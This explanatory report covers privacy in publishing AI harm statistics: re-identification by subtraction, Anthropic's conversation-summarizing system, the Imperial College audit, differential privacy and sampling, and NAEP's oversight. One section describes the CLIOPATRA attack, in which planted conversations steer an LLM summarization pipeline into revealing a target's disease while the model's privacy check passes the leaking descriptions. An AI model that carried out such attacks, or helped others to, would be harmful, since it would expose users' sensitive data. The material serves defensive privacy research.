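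Even with the baker's name deleted from the conversation, someone could identify her by matching the other details to outside sources. About half of the town's 20,000 people are female and roughly one in 80 of those is 47, which leaves about 125 women. Only one of them owns the bakery, and its website probably gives her name.

Language models make this kind of search easy. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used models with web search on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had released after redacting certain details. The models could often match a project that a scientist described to a published paper, which narrowed down who the interviewee was, sometimes to one person. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges anonymization tools by whether someone could still identify the person, rather than by how many names the tools remove.

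Most conversations are less revealing than the baker's. When Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 Claude conversations, about 10 percent contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organization.

### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

Minimum group sizes vary with the data and the organization. Maryland's MLDS Center, which holds records on students and workers, does not normally release counts or percentages for fewer than ten people. Chatterji and colleagues set their minimum at 100 users.

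A company running a harm survey also has to decide whether the minimum applies to the size of a group or to the number of harmful outputs found in it. If it withheld every count below 100, then in a sample of 250,000 turns at GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates, it could publish the figure for sexual content (276 cases) but not those for hate (98) or self-harm (nine). It makes more sense to apply the minimum to group size and accept that some counts of harmful outputs will be small. Nine cases among 250,000 turns reveal almost nothing about any one user, but two cases among 100 anesthesiologists are riskier, especially if colleagues know who uses the product.

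Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent showed low frustration and 29 percent medium. The system withholds the "high" category because it is too small, but 100 − 70 − 29 = 1, so the remaining conversation must be in it. With 10,000 conversations and the same rounded percentages, a reader could tell only that the category contained between zero and about 200.

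Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to something worse, such as someone learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person. That is reasonable when the missing category is frustration and the group is made up of anonymous users. In a harm survey, though, the missing category might be "encouraged self-harm", and the group might be the users of one small product.

Tables with totals give readers more ways to subtract. These invented figures show how many users received a harmful output:

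| | Chat app | Coding agent | Support bot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 46 | 4 | 20 | 70 |
| South | 38 | 15 | 17 | 70 |
| West | 31 | 12 | 22 | 65 |
| Total | 115 | 31 | 59 | 205 |

With a minimum of ten, the company has to withhold the 4, but a reader can recover it from the rest of the row, since 70 − 46 − 20 = 4. If the company also withholds the 20, the reader can still use the column, since 31 − 15 − 12 = 4. Subtraction stops working once the company also withholds the South's 15 and 17. The reader then knows only that the missing number is between 0 and 19.

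Statisticians call these extra deletions complementary suppression. The company has withheld three numbers that were large enough to publish in order to hide one small one. It could instead report the coding agent and the support bot as one group, or leave out the totals.

Two separate reports can leak information in the same way. Suppose a company reports that 212 of a companionship app's 5,040 users in one county received a reply encouraging self-harm. A second report covers only the adult users in that county and puts the number at 209 of 5,037. Both groups are far larger than any usual minimum. Subtracting one from the other shows that the county has three users under 18 and that all three received such a reply. A parent who knows their child uses the app can then tell that the child received one, and can guess what the child had been writing about. To prevent this, the company would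 have to withhold one of the reports or publish the adult figure only for a larger area.

Subtraction works because both reports count the same users. Anthropic thinks combining its studies in this way would be ineffective, since each has its own random sample and time window, but says it would revisit this if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. A harm survey would probably do at least one of these. Pinterest, for example, computes many breakdowns from the same daily sample. A company that reused a sample like this would have to check every new table against all the earlier ones.

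### How Anthropic Insights summarizes conversations

Anthropic now calls its system Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). It turns a sample of conversations into publishable results in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. In the 2024 version, it had to answer open-ended questions in at most two sentences, without names, locations or other identifying details.
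2. Software groups the open-ended answers by meaning. It converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then chooses central points, assigns each answer to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. Numerical and multiple-choice answers need only a tally.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. Both minimums are necessary because one person may have had hundreds of conversations about the same rare illness.
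4. A model writes a short name and description for each remaining group. In 2024, it worked from 50 answers in the group and 50 similar ones outside it, so that the description would show what was distinctive about the group.
5. Claude rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and the system removes any that score below 3. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

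Step 1 might summarize the baker's conversation as "the user asked for advice on closing a small business", and the conversation might end up in a group called "Advise on personal and business insolvency". Neither the summary nor the group name should mention her town, trade or sleeplessness.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a machine-reading run on 100,000 conversations cost less than $50 in 2024, so a company has little financial reason to limit how many conversations its models read.

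They also measured how much private information remained after each step. About 10 percent of conversations were identifying, compared with 1.5 percent of the answers from step 1. None of the final descriptions scored 3 or below. At the 1.5 percent rate, a run on 250,000 conversations would pass about 3,750 identifying answers to the later steps, which would have to remove them.

The measurement depends on the accuracy of the model that assigned the scores. That model correctly judged 98 percent of 1,237 deliberately difficult examples. If it were also wrong about 2 percent of ordinary texts, it could not reliably measure a rate of 1.5 percent. The same problem makes it difficult to measure rare harms with a harm grader. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that failures at different steps may be related. Several layers of protection help less if the same kind of text gets through all of them.

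Anthropic applies fewer privacy protections when it uses the system to find people who break its rules. In the safety work that Tamkin and colleagues describe, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check do not apply, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. A survey of harmful outputs could count as either research or safety work, so users would need to know which rules applied to it.

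### The Imperial College audit

For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic added a staff review of every group's name and description before release. It also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break the protections.

The testers received the group descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, along with a threat model, which is an account of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. In the current version, four outcomes count as privacy harms:

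- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- learning something about the members of a small, identifiable group, such as a local congregation;
- linking an identifiable organization to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

The imagined attacker knows how the system works, has everything Anthropic publishes about the study, and can use public records, social media and the best available AI models. An attack can succeed by narrowing a group to a list of candidates, even if it doesn't identify one person. Anthropic considers a list of 20 candidates much worse when the group is people asking how to end a relationship than when it is people who like swimming.

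The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more if they needed it. They did not re-identify anyone or find any violation of the threat model, but they linked one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project. When many unrelated people use the same tool, their conversations can contain the same distinctive phrases, and some of these can end up in the group's description. Requiring a minimum number of users does not prevent this, because the tool has many users.

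Anthropic did not treat the link as a violation, because nothing in it tied the project to an identifiable person, small group or organization. It still plans to raise the minimums substantially, so that only extremely widely used tools could appear this way, and to change how the system writes descriptions.

The audit is good evidence that a skilled outsider with modern tools would struggle to identify anyone from these particular descriptions. Because the testers started from finished results, it provides little evidence about an attacker who interferes while the system is still collecting conversations.

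### Planted conversations

Minimum group sizes rely on the assumption that a group's members are separate, unconnected people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examines an attack in which the attacker writes some of the conversations. The attacker tries to get these conversations into the same group as a target's conversation, and to influence the models so that the published description reveals something the target said.

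The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system or any real users. They built a local copy and ran it with four families of models. They then mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and tried to find out which disease each invented patient had. The attacker's position was favorable in several ways:

- The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and at least one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases.
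- The attacker knew which models the system used and how large a group had to be.
- The target's conversation was always in the sample.
- The attacker could read the resulting descriptions.

When the attacker named a disease only if a description seemed to reveal it, the results were as follows.

| Models running the copy | Symptoms known | Other conversations analyzed | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease |
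|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Llama | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Gemma | 1 | 1,000 | 19% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

When the attacker knew one symptom, the named disease was correct 98.4 percent of the time with Qwen and every time with the other three models. An attacker who saw no descriptions and guessed from the patient's age, gender and symptom was right for 22 percent of targets. The difference in certainty matters because an attacker who is guessing cannot tell which guesses are right.

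The headline figure of 65 percent comes from Qwen. The prompts in Anthropic's system were written for Claude, which leaked much less. Each test had 100 targets, so the 17 percent result represents 17 answers, all correct, which is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 84 percent. The 2 percent at the largest scale represents only two patients. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few such cases are a serious breach, since privacy should hold for every user, not just the average one.

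Some of the leakage came from the first step, before the planted conversations had any effect. Claude's short answers mentioned the patient's disease for 49 percent of the medical conversations and the patient's gender for 53 percent. A disease does not identify anyone by itself, which may be why a model checking for names and addresses can accept such answers. But someone who already knows enough about a patient to recognize the rest of the description can learn the patient's disease from it.

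The final privacy check rejected none of the 163 group descriptions, across the four model families, from which the attacker confidently extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often on the grounds that the text contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Human reviewers might have noticed some of these descriptions, but the researchers also tested a disguised version of the attack whose results looked harmless. With Claude, it worked almost as often as the undisguised version.

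### Could it work on the real system?

Anthropic says such an attack is possible but so difficult that it would take far more effort than the reward would justify. It publishes a study's dates only afterward, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would have to end up in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, form a group above the minimum size, and pass both automated and human review.

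Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test this kind of attacker. They argue that opening the system to outside researchers lets more people, including the researchers' acquaintances, know a study's design in advance. Privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to plant a very large number of conversations, possibly millions. They cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

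Anthropic's threat model considers malicious researchers separately from people who plant conversations. Anthropic reasons that researchers never see individual conversations and that staff closely review each study's design. Neither safeguard would stop a researcher from planting conversations or telling a friend the study's questions. This weakens Anthropic's argument that an attacker who plants conversations wouldn't know those questions.

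Random sampling is a better defense. Suppose that a study samples one conversation in 1,000 and drops groups with fewer than 50 sampled conversations. An attacker would need to plant about 50,000 conversations to expect 50 of them in the sample. The chance that the sample included the target's conversation would still be only 0.1 percent, however many the attacker planted. If the target had discussed the illness in 20 conversations, the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 2 percent. An attacker willing to expose anyone would have better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues leave that case to future work.

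The question matters more when results are released publicly than it did when only Anthropic's staff saw them. Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, noted that the attack took place in lab conditions and that Anthropic might not need a mathematical guarantee for Clio, partly because it was not sharing the data publicly. In August 2026, Anthropic published the group descriptions from its pilot. Tamkin and colleagues had thought formal guarantees were hard to apply to free text, but *Urania* (2025) and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) explore ways to provide them.

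Neither side has tested the attack under realistic conditions. Anthropic could test it without risk to users by inventing a target, letting outside testers plant conversations from accounts it controls, and running the full system with its usual sampling and review. If the testers failed even when they knew the dates and questions, Anthropic's position would be much stronger.

### Publishing counts instead of descriptions

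A harm survey can avoid much of this problem because it does not need to publish free text. If a grader can only answer "harmful" or "not harmful" to each question, the published result cannot include the name of a disease or a company. An attacker could still trick the grader into giving the wrong label, which would distort the harm rate but not reveal what anyone wrote.

Annamalai and colleagues consider open-ended data extraction unlikely in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, which used predefined categories, but they point to two remaining weaknesses. First, planted accounts can push a small group over the minimum. If 99 of the 100 users in a published group belong to an attacker who knows that none of them received a harmful output, a count of one must refer to the remaining user. Minimums therefore work best for groups too broad for anyone to fill with fake accounts, such as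 all adult users in a country.

Detailed combinations of labels are the other weakness. Twenty yes-or-no harm labels can form more than a million patterns, so a rare pattern could single out one conversation. Publishing 20 separate rates for a large group reveals very little, but publishing each conversation's row of labels, even without the text, could let someone who knew part of a conversation find the rest of its labels.

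Fixed categories are also better for measuring how common something is. Anthropic recommends them for this and warns against using the free-text groups to make strong claims about how common harms are. Two runs on the same conversations produce different free-text groups. Each conversation can belong to only one group, although about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Because the system drops small groups, it could miss a rare harm completely.

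Free-text descriptions are still useful for discovering harms that nobody has defined yet. A company can keep those descriptions internal, write a fixed definition for each new harm they reveal, and publish only the resulting counts.

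## Random noise as a privacy guarantee, and what sampling adds

An attacker who plants all but one of the accounts in a group can work out the remaining user's result because the published count is exact. Adding a small random number to the count before publication leaves the attacker uncertain.

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much randomness is enough. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's data. A publication method M meets the standard if, for every such pair and every set S of results it might publish,

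Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

No single person's data can make a result much more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A second number, δ (delta), allows a tiny chance that the limit fails, and the simplest methods set δ to zero.

The limit also restricts what the attacker can learn from the count. Suppose the attacker initially puts the chance that the remaining user received a harmful output at 10 percent. A count published at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 23 percent, however many fake accounts the attacker controls. The maximum is 11 percent at ε = 0.1 and more than 99.9 percent at ε = 10. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (Drechsler and Bailie, 2026) cites ε = 10 as the upper limit of a meaningful guarantee.

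### Protecting users rather than turns

The guarantee covers whatever differs between D and D′. If that is a single turn, the published results hide whether the turn was in the data but can still reveal whether the user was. For someone who discussed an illness in 50 turns, an ε of 1 per turn can add up to 50, which raises the limit on the probability ratio to e⁵⁰, a 22-digit number that offers almost no protection. To protect users, the company has to treat all of a user's turns in the survey period as one unit.

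The ε values of repeated releases add up in the same way. A weekly report at ε = 1 gives someone who uses the product every week a total ε of up to 52 for the year. A company that publishes regularly therefore needs a yearly limit on ε, which it divides among its reports.

### How much noise a harm count needs

The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to protect a count. Take the 98 hateful outputs expected in 250,000 turns at GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate. The company first works out the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one user's data can change it. With one turn per user, the sensitivity is 1. The company then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), with

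b = sensitivity / ε.

Suppose ε is 1 and the published figure is 100. If the true count is 98, the noise was 2, which has a probability proportional to e⁻². Without one of the affected users, the true count would be 97 and the noise would have been 3, with a probability proportional to e⁻³. The first probability is e times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b, or 1.4 here. The sampling error of the count is √98, or about 9.9, and adding the noise raises the total error only to √(98 + 2), or 10, so protecting privacy this way barely reduces accuracy.

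The counts need much more noise when one user can affect them more. If the sample includes up to 50 turns per user, all 50 could be harmful, so the sensitivity is 50 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 71. Publishing 20 harm categories also requires more noise, even with one turn per user. One reply can be hateful, violent and sexual at once, so a single user could change every count. The company has to split ε = 1 into 20 parts of 0.05, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in each count to about 28.

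The table shows the relative standard error of three counts, with sampling error and noise combined. The last column leaves out the extra sampling error from clustering by user.

| Category (cases in 250,000 turns) | No noise | One count, one turn per user | 20 counts, one turn per user | One count, up to 50 turns per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (276) | 6% | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Hate (98) | 10% | 10% | 31% | 73% |
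| Self-harm (9) | 33% | 36% | over 300% | over 700% |

In the 20-category release, the published self-harm count would be below zero about a third of the time.

A company can add less noise if it caps what each user contributes. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that a cap set too low biases the totals, while one set too high adds unnecessary noise. Their system at Google sets the cap near the 83rd percentile of users' contributions, which it estimates from a separate random part of the data. This estimate also needs noise, because otherwise an attacker could plant 82 records with small contributions and 17 with large ones, so that the target's record fell exactly on the 83rd percentile and the cap revealed the size of the target's contribution.

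In a harm survey, the cap can apply to harmful outputs instead of turns. Few users receive more than one or two harmful outputs, so counting at most two per user would usually lose little and would reduce the noise from 71 to 2.8. But if 20 harmful outputs reached the same four users, the capped count would be eight. Counting the users who received at least one harmful output avoids this bias and needs noise of only 1.4. The rate per user is therefore easy to publish safely, but a grader must read the most turns to measure it.

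### Which tables survive

Noise barely affects totals for a few common harms, or breakdowns of those totals into a few large groups. If every user belongs to only one group, such as a country, one user can change only one group's count, and the company doesn't have to split ε among the groups. Detecting a doubling in hateful outputs takes about 60,000 turns per group, with about 23 hateful outputs in the group with the lower rate. Noise of 1.4 hardly changes that comparison, but noise of 28 would hide the doubling. A company could therefore publish counts by country for two or three harms, but not for all 20. It would have to split ε further if it added breakdowns by age and occupation, because each user would appear in all three tables.

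Counts in small cells are too noisy to be useful even at the lowest noise level. A true count of two harmful outputs among 100 anesthesiologists could appear as anything from −1 to 5. Enough noise to hide one anesthesiologist's experience also makes it hard to tell two cases from none.

A larger sample reduces the relative error because the noise depends on sensitivity and ε, not on the number of turns. With 2.5 million turns instead of 250,000, the 20-category release would have a relative standard error of 4 percent for hate and 32 percent for self-harm. But a grader would have to read ten times as many conversations to make the published table both private and accurate.

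Sampling weights increase the noise, because it has to be large enough to hide the person with the largest weight. In the earlier example of 20,000 labels concentrated on high-risk turns, each ordinary turn represented about 20 times as much traffic as a high-risk one. At ε = 1, with one turn per user, the noise in the harm rate would be about 8 per 100,000 turns, raising the relative standard error from 19 to 29 percent. Adjusting for nonresponse adds a further complication, because one person's data can change everyone else's weight. Drechsler and Bailie suggest making weights more even, which would reduce the noise but add some bias.

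The total ε can grow quickly in large official surveys. Drechsler and Bailie calculate that publishing 64,000 simple counts from the American Community Survey at a total ε of 10 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 9,000 in each count. Reducing the standard deviation to about 316 would raise the total ε to 286, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. More efficient methods exist, but none can yet handle a survey of that size and complexity. In 2022, the Census Bureau concluded that "the science does not yet exist" to apply differential privacy to this survey.

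### Does being sampled protect people?

Sampling alone gives no strong differential privacy guarantee, as Bun, Drechsler and colleagues (2020) explain in *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes*. Suppose a company chooses ten of its 1,000 users at random and publishes their exact records. Each user had a 99 percent chance of being left out, but the ten who were chosen are fully exposed.

Sampling can, however, strengthen a release that already contains noise. Suppose a method satisfies ε for the people in the sample, and each person entered the sample by simple random selection at rate r. For the whole population, the guarantee is then

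ε′ = log(1 + r(e^ε − 1)).

Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proved this for fixed-size samples and for samples in which each person is selected independently. At r = 0.01, an ε of 1 becomes about 0.017. A weak guarantee benefits much less, since an ε of 10 falls only to 5.4.

A company can use the formula in reverse to add less noise. If it wants ε = 1 and keeps secret which one person in 100 it sampled, the exact formula allows it to start from an ε of 5.15, so it needs about a fifth of the usual noise. In the 20-category release, this cuts the noise in each count from 28 to 5.5, and the relative standard error for hate from 31 to about 12 percent. Bun and colleagues use the same sampling rate but conclude that a hundredth of the usual noise would be enough, because they rely on the approximation that ε shrinks in proportion to r, which holds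 only when ε is small.

The extra privacy from sampling depends on keeping the sample secret. If an attacker knows that a particular user was selected, that user is protected only by the original ε of 5.15, which could let the attacker's suspicion grow from 10 percent to 95 percent. NAEP can't keep its sample secret, because classmates see who takes the test. An AI company can, because it can draw its sample from stored conversations without anyone outside the company, including the users themselves, knowing who is in it.

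### Why clusters add almost nothing

The formula assumes that people enter the sample more or less independently. In a cluster sample, everyone in a school or product enters together, and the result can reveal which cluster the survey chose. An earlier version of the research, *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling (Working Paper)* (2020), gives an example with two clusters. The survey picks one at random and publishes a noisy count of its members. The first cluster is either empty or contains one person, and the second contains b people. The published count is 0 more often if the first cluster is empty, by a factor of

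(1 + e^(−εb)) / (e^(−ε) + e^(−εb)).

In both the top and the bottom of this fraction, the first term comes from the first cluster and the second term from the second cluster. The logarithm of the factor shows how much privacy the person in the first cluster loses. At ε = 1, independent selection at a rate of one half would give 0.62. The two-cluster survey gives:

- 0.62 if b is 1;
- 0.81 if b is 2;
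- 0.99 if b is 5.

With five people in the second cluster, sampling improves the guarantee by about 1 percent. A result near zero almost certainly came from the first cluster, so the attacker can infer which cluster the survey chose.

Making the clusters similar hardly improves privacy. Bun and colleagues also consider two clusters of equal size, drawn from the same population, and count a trait that half the population has. With 10,000 people in each cluster, the two counts will typically differ by dozens, while the noise at ε = 1 is about 1.4, so the published count again shows which cluster the survey chose.

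### When the design depends on the data

A sampling design can weaken the guarantee if it depends on people's data. Suppose a survey takes one in 100 people from each stratum and rounds to the nearest whole number. It takes one person from a stratum of 149 and two from a stratum of 150, so one extra person changes the sample size. When a survey divides a fixed total among many strata in proportion to their size, one extra person can change the rounding in all of them. With 50 strata, a nominal ε of 1 could become as much as 50.

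Random rounding largely solves this problem. The survey would take two people from the stratum of 149 with 49 percent probability, and from the stratum of 150 with 50 percent probability. The working paper conjectured that this would restore the benefit of sampling, and the later version proved it.

Neyman allocation makes a harm estimate more precise by sampling more turns from high-risk strata, but its privacy problem is harder to fix. Drechsler and Bailie expect it to weaken privacy in most cases, because the number of turns drawn from a stratum depends on the outcomes of the people in it. When a harm is rare, one user's harmful output can noticeably change the estimated rate and therefore the whole allocation. A company could avoid this by basing the allocation on rates it had already published with noise, since reusing a protected result causes no further privacy loss.

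Even with a fixed allocation, sampling protects users unevenly, and the users with the least protection are often those with the most sensitive conversations. If the survey selects one in 100 ordinary users and one in five high-risk users, an ε of 1 becomes 0.017 for the first group and 0.30 for the second.

### NAEP's design applied to AI use

Most large surveys select people in several stages. Drechsler and Bailie conclude that sampling generally strengthens privacy only at the stages that select individuals or households. Selecting schools at intervals from a sorted list, as NAEP does, adds no privacy if an attacker knows the list's order.

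About 7 percent of public-school fourth-graders take part in the state assessments. If NAEP drew them independently, the formula would turn an ε of 1 into 0.11. Counting only the selection of students within a school gives a weaker result that depends on the size of the grade:

| Students in the grade | Chance of selection once the school is chosen | ε = 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 0.16 |
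| 100 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 52 or fewer | 100% | 1 |

NCES doesn't use this calculation, and its published sample sizes and visible testing would undermine it. The same reasoning applies to a survey that selects AI products and then users within them. If it selects one in 10 products and one in 1,000 users of each, the formula should use only the second rate. If a support bot has so few customers that the survey includes them all, sampling adds no protection.

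A survey of one large product can avoid the problem by drawing users at random from the company's records. Drawing turns instead would make heavy users more likely to be selected. At a rate of one turn in 1,000, someone with 1,000 turns has a 63 percent chance of being in the sample, so sampling adds little to their privacy. The company should base its guarantee on the user with the highest chance of selection. For a survey with several stages, it would be safer to add enough noise to meet the guarantee without relying on sampling.

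### Urania's private summaries

Counts are easy to protect, but a company may also want to discover what people use a chatbot for. *Urania*, from Google researchers, produces written summaries of conversations with a differential privacy guarantee from start to finish:

1. As in Anthropic Insights, a language model summarizes each conversation and software converts the summary into numbers.
2. A clustering method with built-in noise chooses central points, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
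3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small ones. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words.
4. A language model writes a description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private details. It also limits what an attacker can extract with planted conversations like those in *CLIOPATRA*, because the final model never receives the target's text.

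The researchers tested the system on public chatbot conversations and measured what share of the topics found by a non-private version it preserved. It preserved 91 percent without noise, 72 percent at a total ε of about 17, and 8 percent at about 5. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between those two values of ε.

The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary version described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the private version described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model still chose the private summaries as better in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, but its average ratings for both kinds were below 1.4 out of 5.

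To test for leaks, the researchers tried to tell from the summaries whether a set of 100 conversations included one invented medical conversation. They scored 0.53 with the private system and 0.58 with the ordinary one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. This is weak evidence of better protection, since the simple attack barely worked on either system. The private system ran at an ε of 21, which is too high to give a meaningful mathematical guarantee.

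Noise makes rare harms especially hard to discover. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIP* that a private system can miss categories whose counts fall below its threshold, especially when it divides ε among many attributes. Their system uses a language model to suggest categories that the data did not reveal. This could help fill gaps in a survey's list of harms, but it could not show how often a suggested harm occurs if the noise is larger than the count.

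### Google's study of image requests

In November 2026, Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which used Urania on a much larger scale. The study covered 2.1 million Gemini conversations from 90 days in early 2026, all involving Nano Banana, Google's image-generation models. No one looked at an individual prompt or image. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and measured 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. They dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations and published some results by country.

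The total ε was at most 0.04, far stricter than in the original tests. That figure probably includes the benefit of random sampling. Without that benefit, splitting 0.04 among just the 21 features would add noise of about 740 to each count, making the results for small countries useless. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone with 100 conversations in the data could have a total ε of up to 4, enough to raise a 10 percent suspicion to 86 percent.

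The study shows that a company can publish detailed usage figures under a formal privacy guarantee, but it did not measure harm because it analyzed what users asked for, not what the model produced. In Bangladesh, for example, 35 percent of conversations included a request to change clothing. Such a request could come from a shop preparing a catalog or from someone trying to undress a classmate, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

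The privacy rules also prevented people from checking the model's labels against the conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat the results as a rough guide rather than precise measurements. A rough guide is reasonable for lighting requests, but not for a rare harm, where false alarms, which added noise does not correct, can outnumber real cases.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from published results, not what a company collects, so two companies could publish at the same ε while storing very different amounts of data. OpenAI does not keep the prompts and replies of eligible API customers after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention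 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

The guarantee also doesn't stop employees or models from reading conversations before the company adds the noise. Cheu and colleagues combine it with secure hardware to prevent this. Users' devices encrypt the data, and only approved programs running inside the hardware can decrypt it, so Google's staff receive only the noisy totals. The researchers acknowledge that someone might still learn something from the size of the encrypted data or the time a program takes, among other clues.

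Published counts can also reveal sensitive facts about whole groups. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 teenagers who use a companionship app in one county received a reply encouraging self-harm. With noise of 1.4, the published count might be 899 or 902. A parent who knows that their child uses the app will conclude that the child probably received such a reply. The result would be nearly the same without that child's data, so differential privacy permits the inference. Preventing it would require a separate decision not to publish results for that group.

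## Who holds the conversations, and who can check the estimate

For most AI products, one company stores the conversations, defines the harms, draws the sample, runs the grader and decides what to publish. Users' privacy therefore depends on that company applying noise and minimum group sizes correctly, and the harm rate is informative only if the company measured it honestly.

NAEP divides these jobs between NCES, which runs the survey, and a separate governing board, which sets policy. Federal law requires both confidentiality and publication. A school can decline to take part, but it can't pick its strongest students for the test or mark the answers.

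A company can make its product look safer without falsifying anything by leaving banned accounts out of the sampling frame, narrowing the definition of a harm, or publishing only favorable results. Suppose it measures 20 harms every quarter, each with a relative standard error of 10 percent, and none of the true rates changes. From one quarter to the next, about ten of the estimates will fall by chance, by an average of 11 percent. If the company publishes only those ten, readers will wrongly conclude that the product has become safer. Announcing the list of harms and the publication dates in advance would prevent this.

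Companies sometimes publish results that count against them. OpenAI's researchers, for example, disclosed two errors that had favored their forecasting method. But these disclosures are voluntary. Pinterest measures prevalence every day but keeps its figures confidential.

### Staff cuts at NAEP's agency

An independent agency also needs enough staff to do its work. In March 2025, the Department of Education dismissed most of the staff of its Institute of Education Sciences, which includes NCES. According to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, NCES had 104 staff in January 2025 and 12 a year later, after falling even lower in between. Sparks (2026) reports in *Education Data Collection Has Cratered Under Trump. Can It Be Rebuilt?* that the cuts left three people to run NAEP, the school directory that supplies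 its sampling frame, and other major projects.

The cuts also weakened NAEP's legal protections. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), an agency may use people's answers only for statistics. The law also requires agencies to secure computer systems, track who opens the data and why, and keep records that show compliance, according to the Data Quality Campaign (2025), an education data advocacy group. This work takes staff time, and NCES cited staffing changes as its reason for withdrawing the CIPSEA pledge.

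Critics disagree about how much protection students lost. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Leadership Conference Comments on National Assessment of Educational Progress* calls the withdrawal a regression in student privacy. EdTrust's *Joint Comment on 2026 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* describes the remaining law, the Education Sciences Reform Act, as strong if the department follows it, but criticizes the department for not explaining the decision. NCES also dropped the pledge from its survey of private schools. In April 2026 it said it would consider restoring the pledge in future rounds of that survey, according to the Department of Education's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request; Private School Universe Survey* (2026).

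The institute began rebuilding in September 2025. GAO counted at least nine hires, at least seven of them people the department had dismissed. GAO also found that the institute had no workforce plan, and that as of September 2026 one person was both its acting director and the acting commissioner of NCES. *Comment of Agora Education Research on the NCES Request for Information* (Grim, 2026) describes a survey of staff who had left NCES since late 2024. Of the 71 who responded, more than two-thirds said their expertise had been unique or nearly unique within the agency. Former staff have an interest in seeing the agency rehire, but GAO's findings also suggest a loss of expertise.

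The Department of Education has kept NAEP going, and it reports that Education Secretary Linda McMahon has called the survey the benchmark for judging American education. But NCES published the 2024 science results late, and the governing board voted to reduce NAEP's scope for the next eight years, according to the American Statistical Association's *National Center for Education Statistics*.

Martinez and Provasnik (2026) argue in *A Vision and Strategy for Remaking the National Center for Education Statistics* that a federal statistical agency is the right body to produce national education figures because it can combine scientific rigor with political independence. The cuts show that a government can weaken both without repealing any of the laws that protect them. A public agency that measured AI harm rates would face the same risk. An AI company has plenty of engineers and computing power,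 but it also has a stake in the result.

### The terms of Anthropic's pilot

In a pilot, Anthropic gave outsiders some control over a study but kept the data itself. The outsiders were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic chose them partly for expertise it lacked and partly because it already knew and trusted them. Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations and saw only grouped results.

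The contracts let Anthropic review the work on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic paid for the runs, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions before each run. The researchers had about 60 days to write up their findings after receiving the results. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its method, but not to their conclusions.

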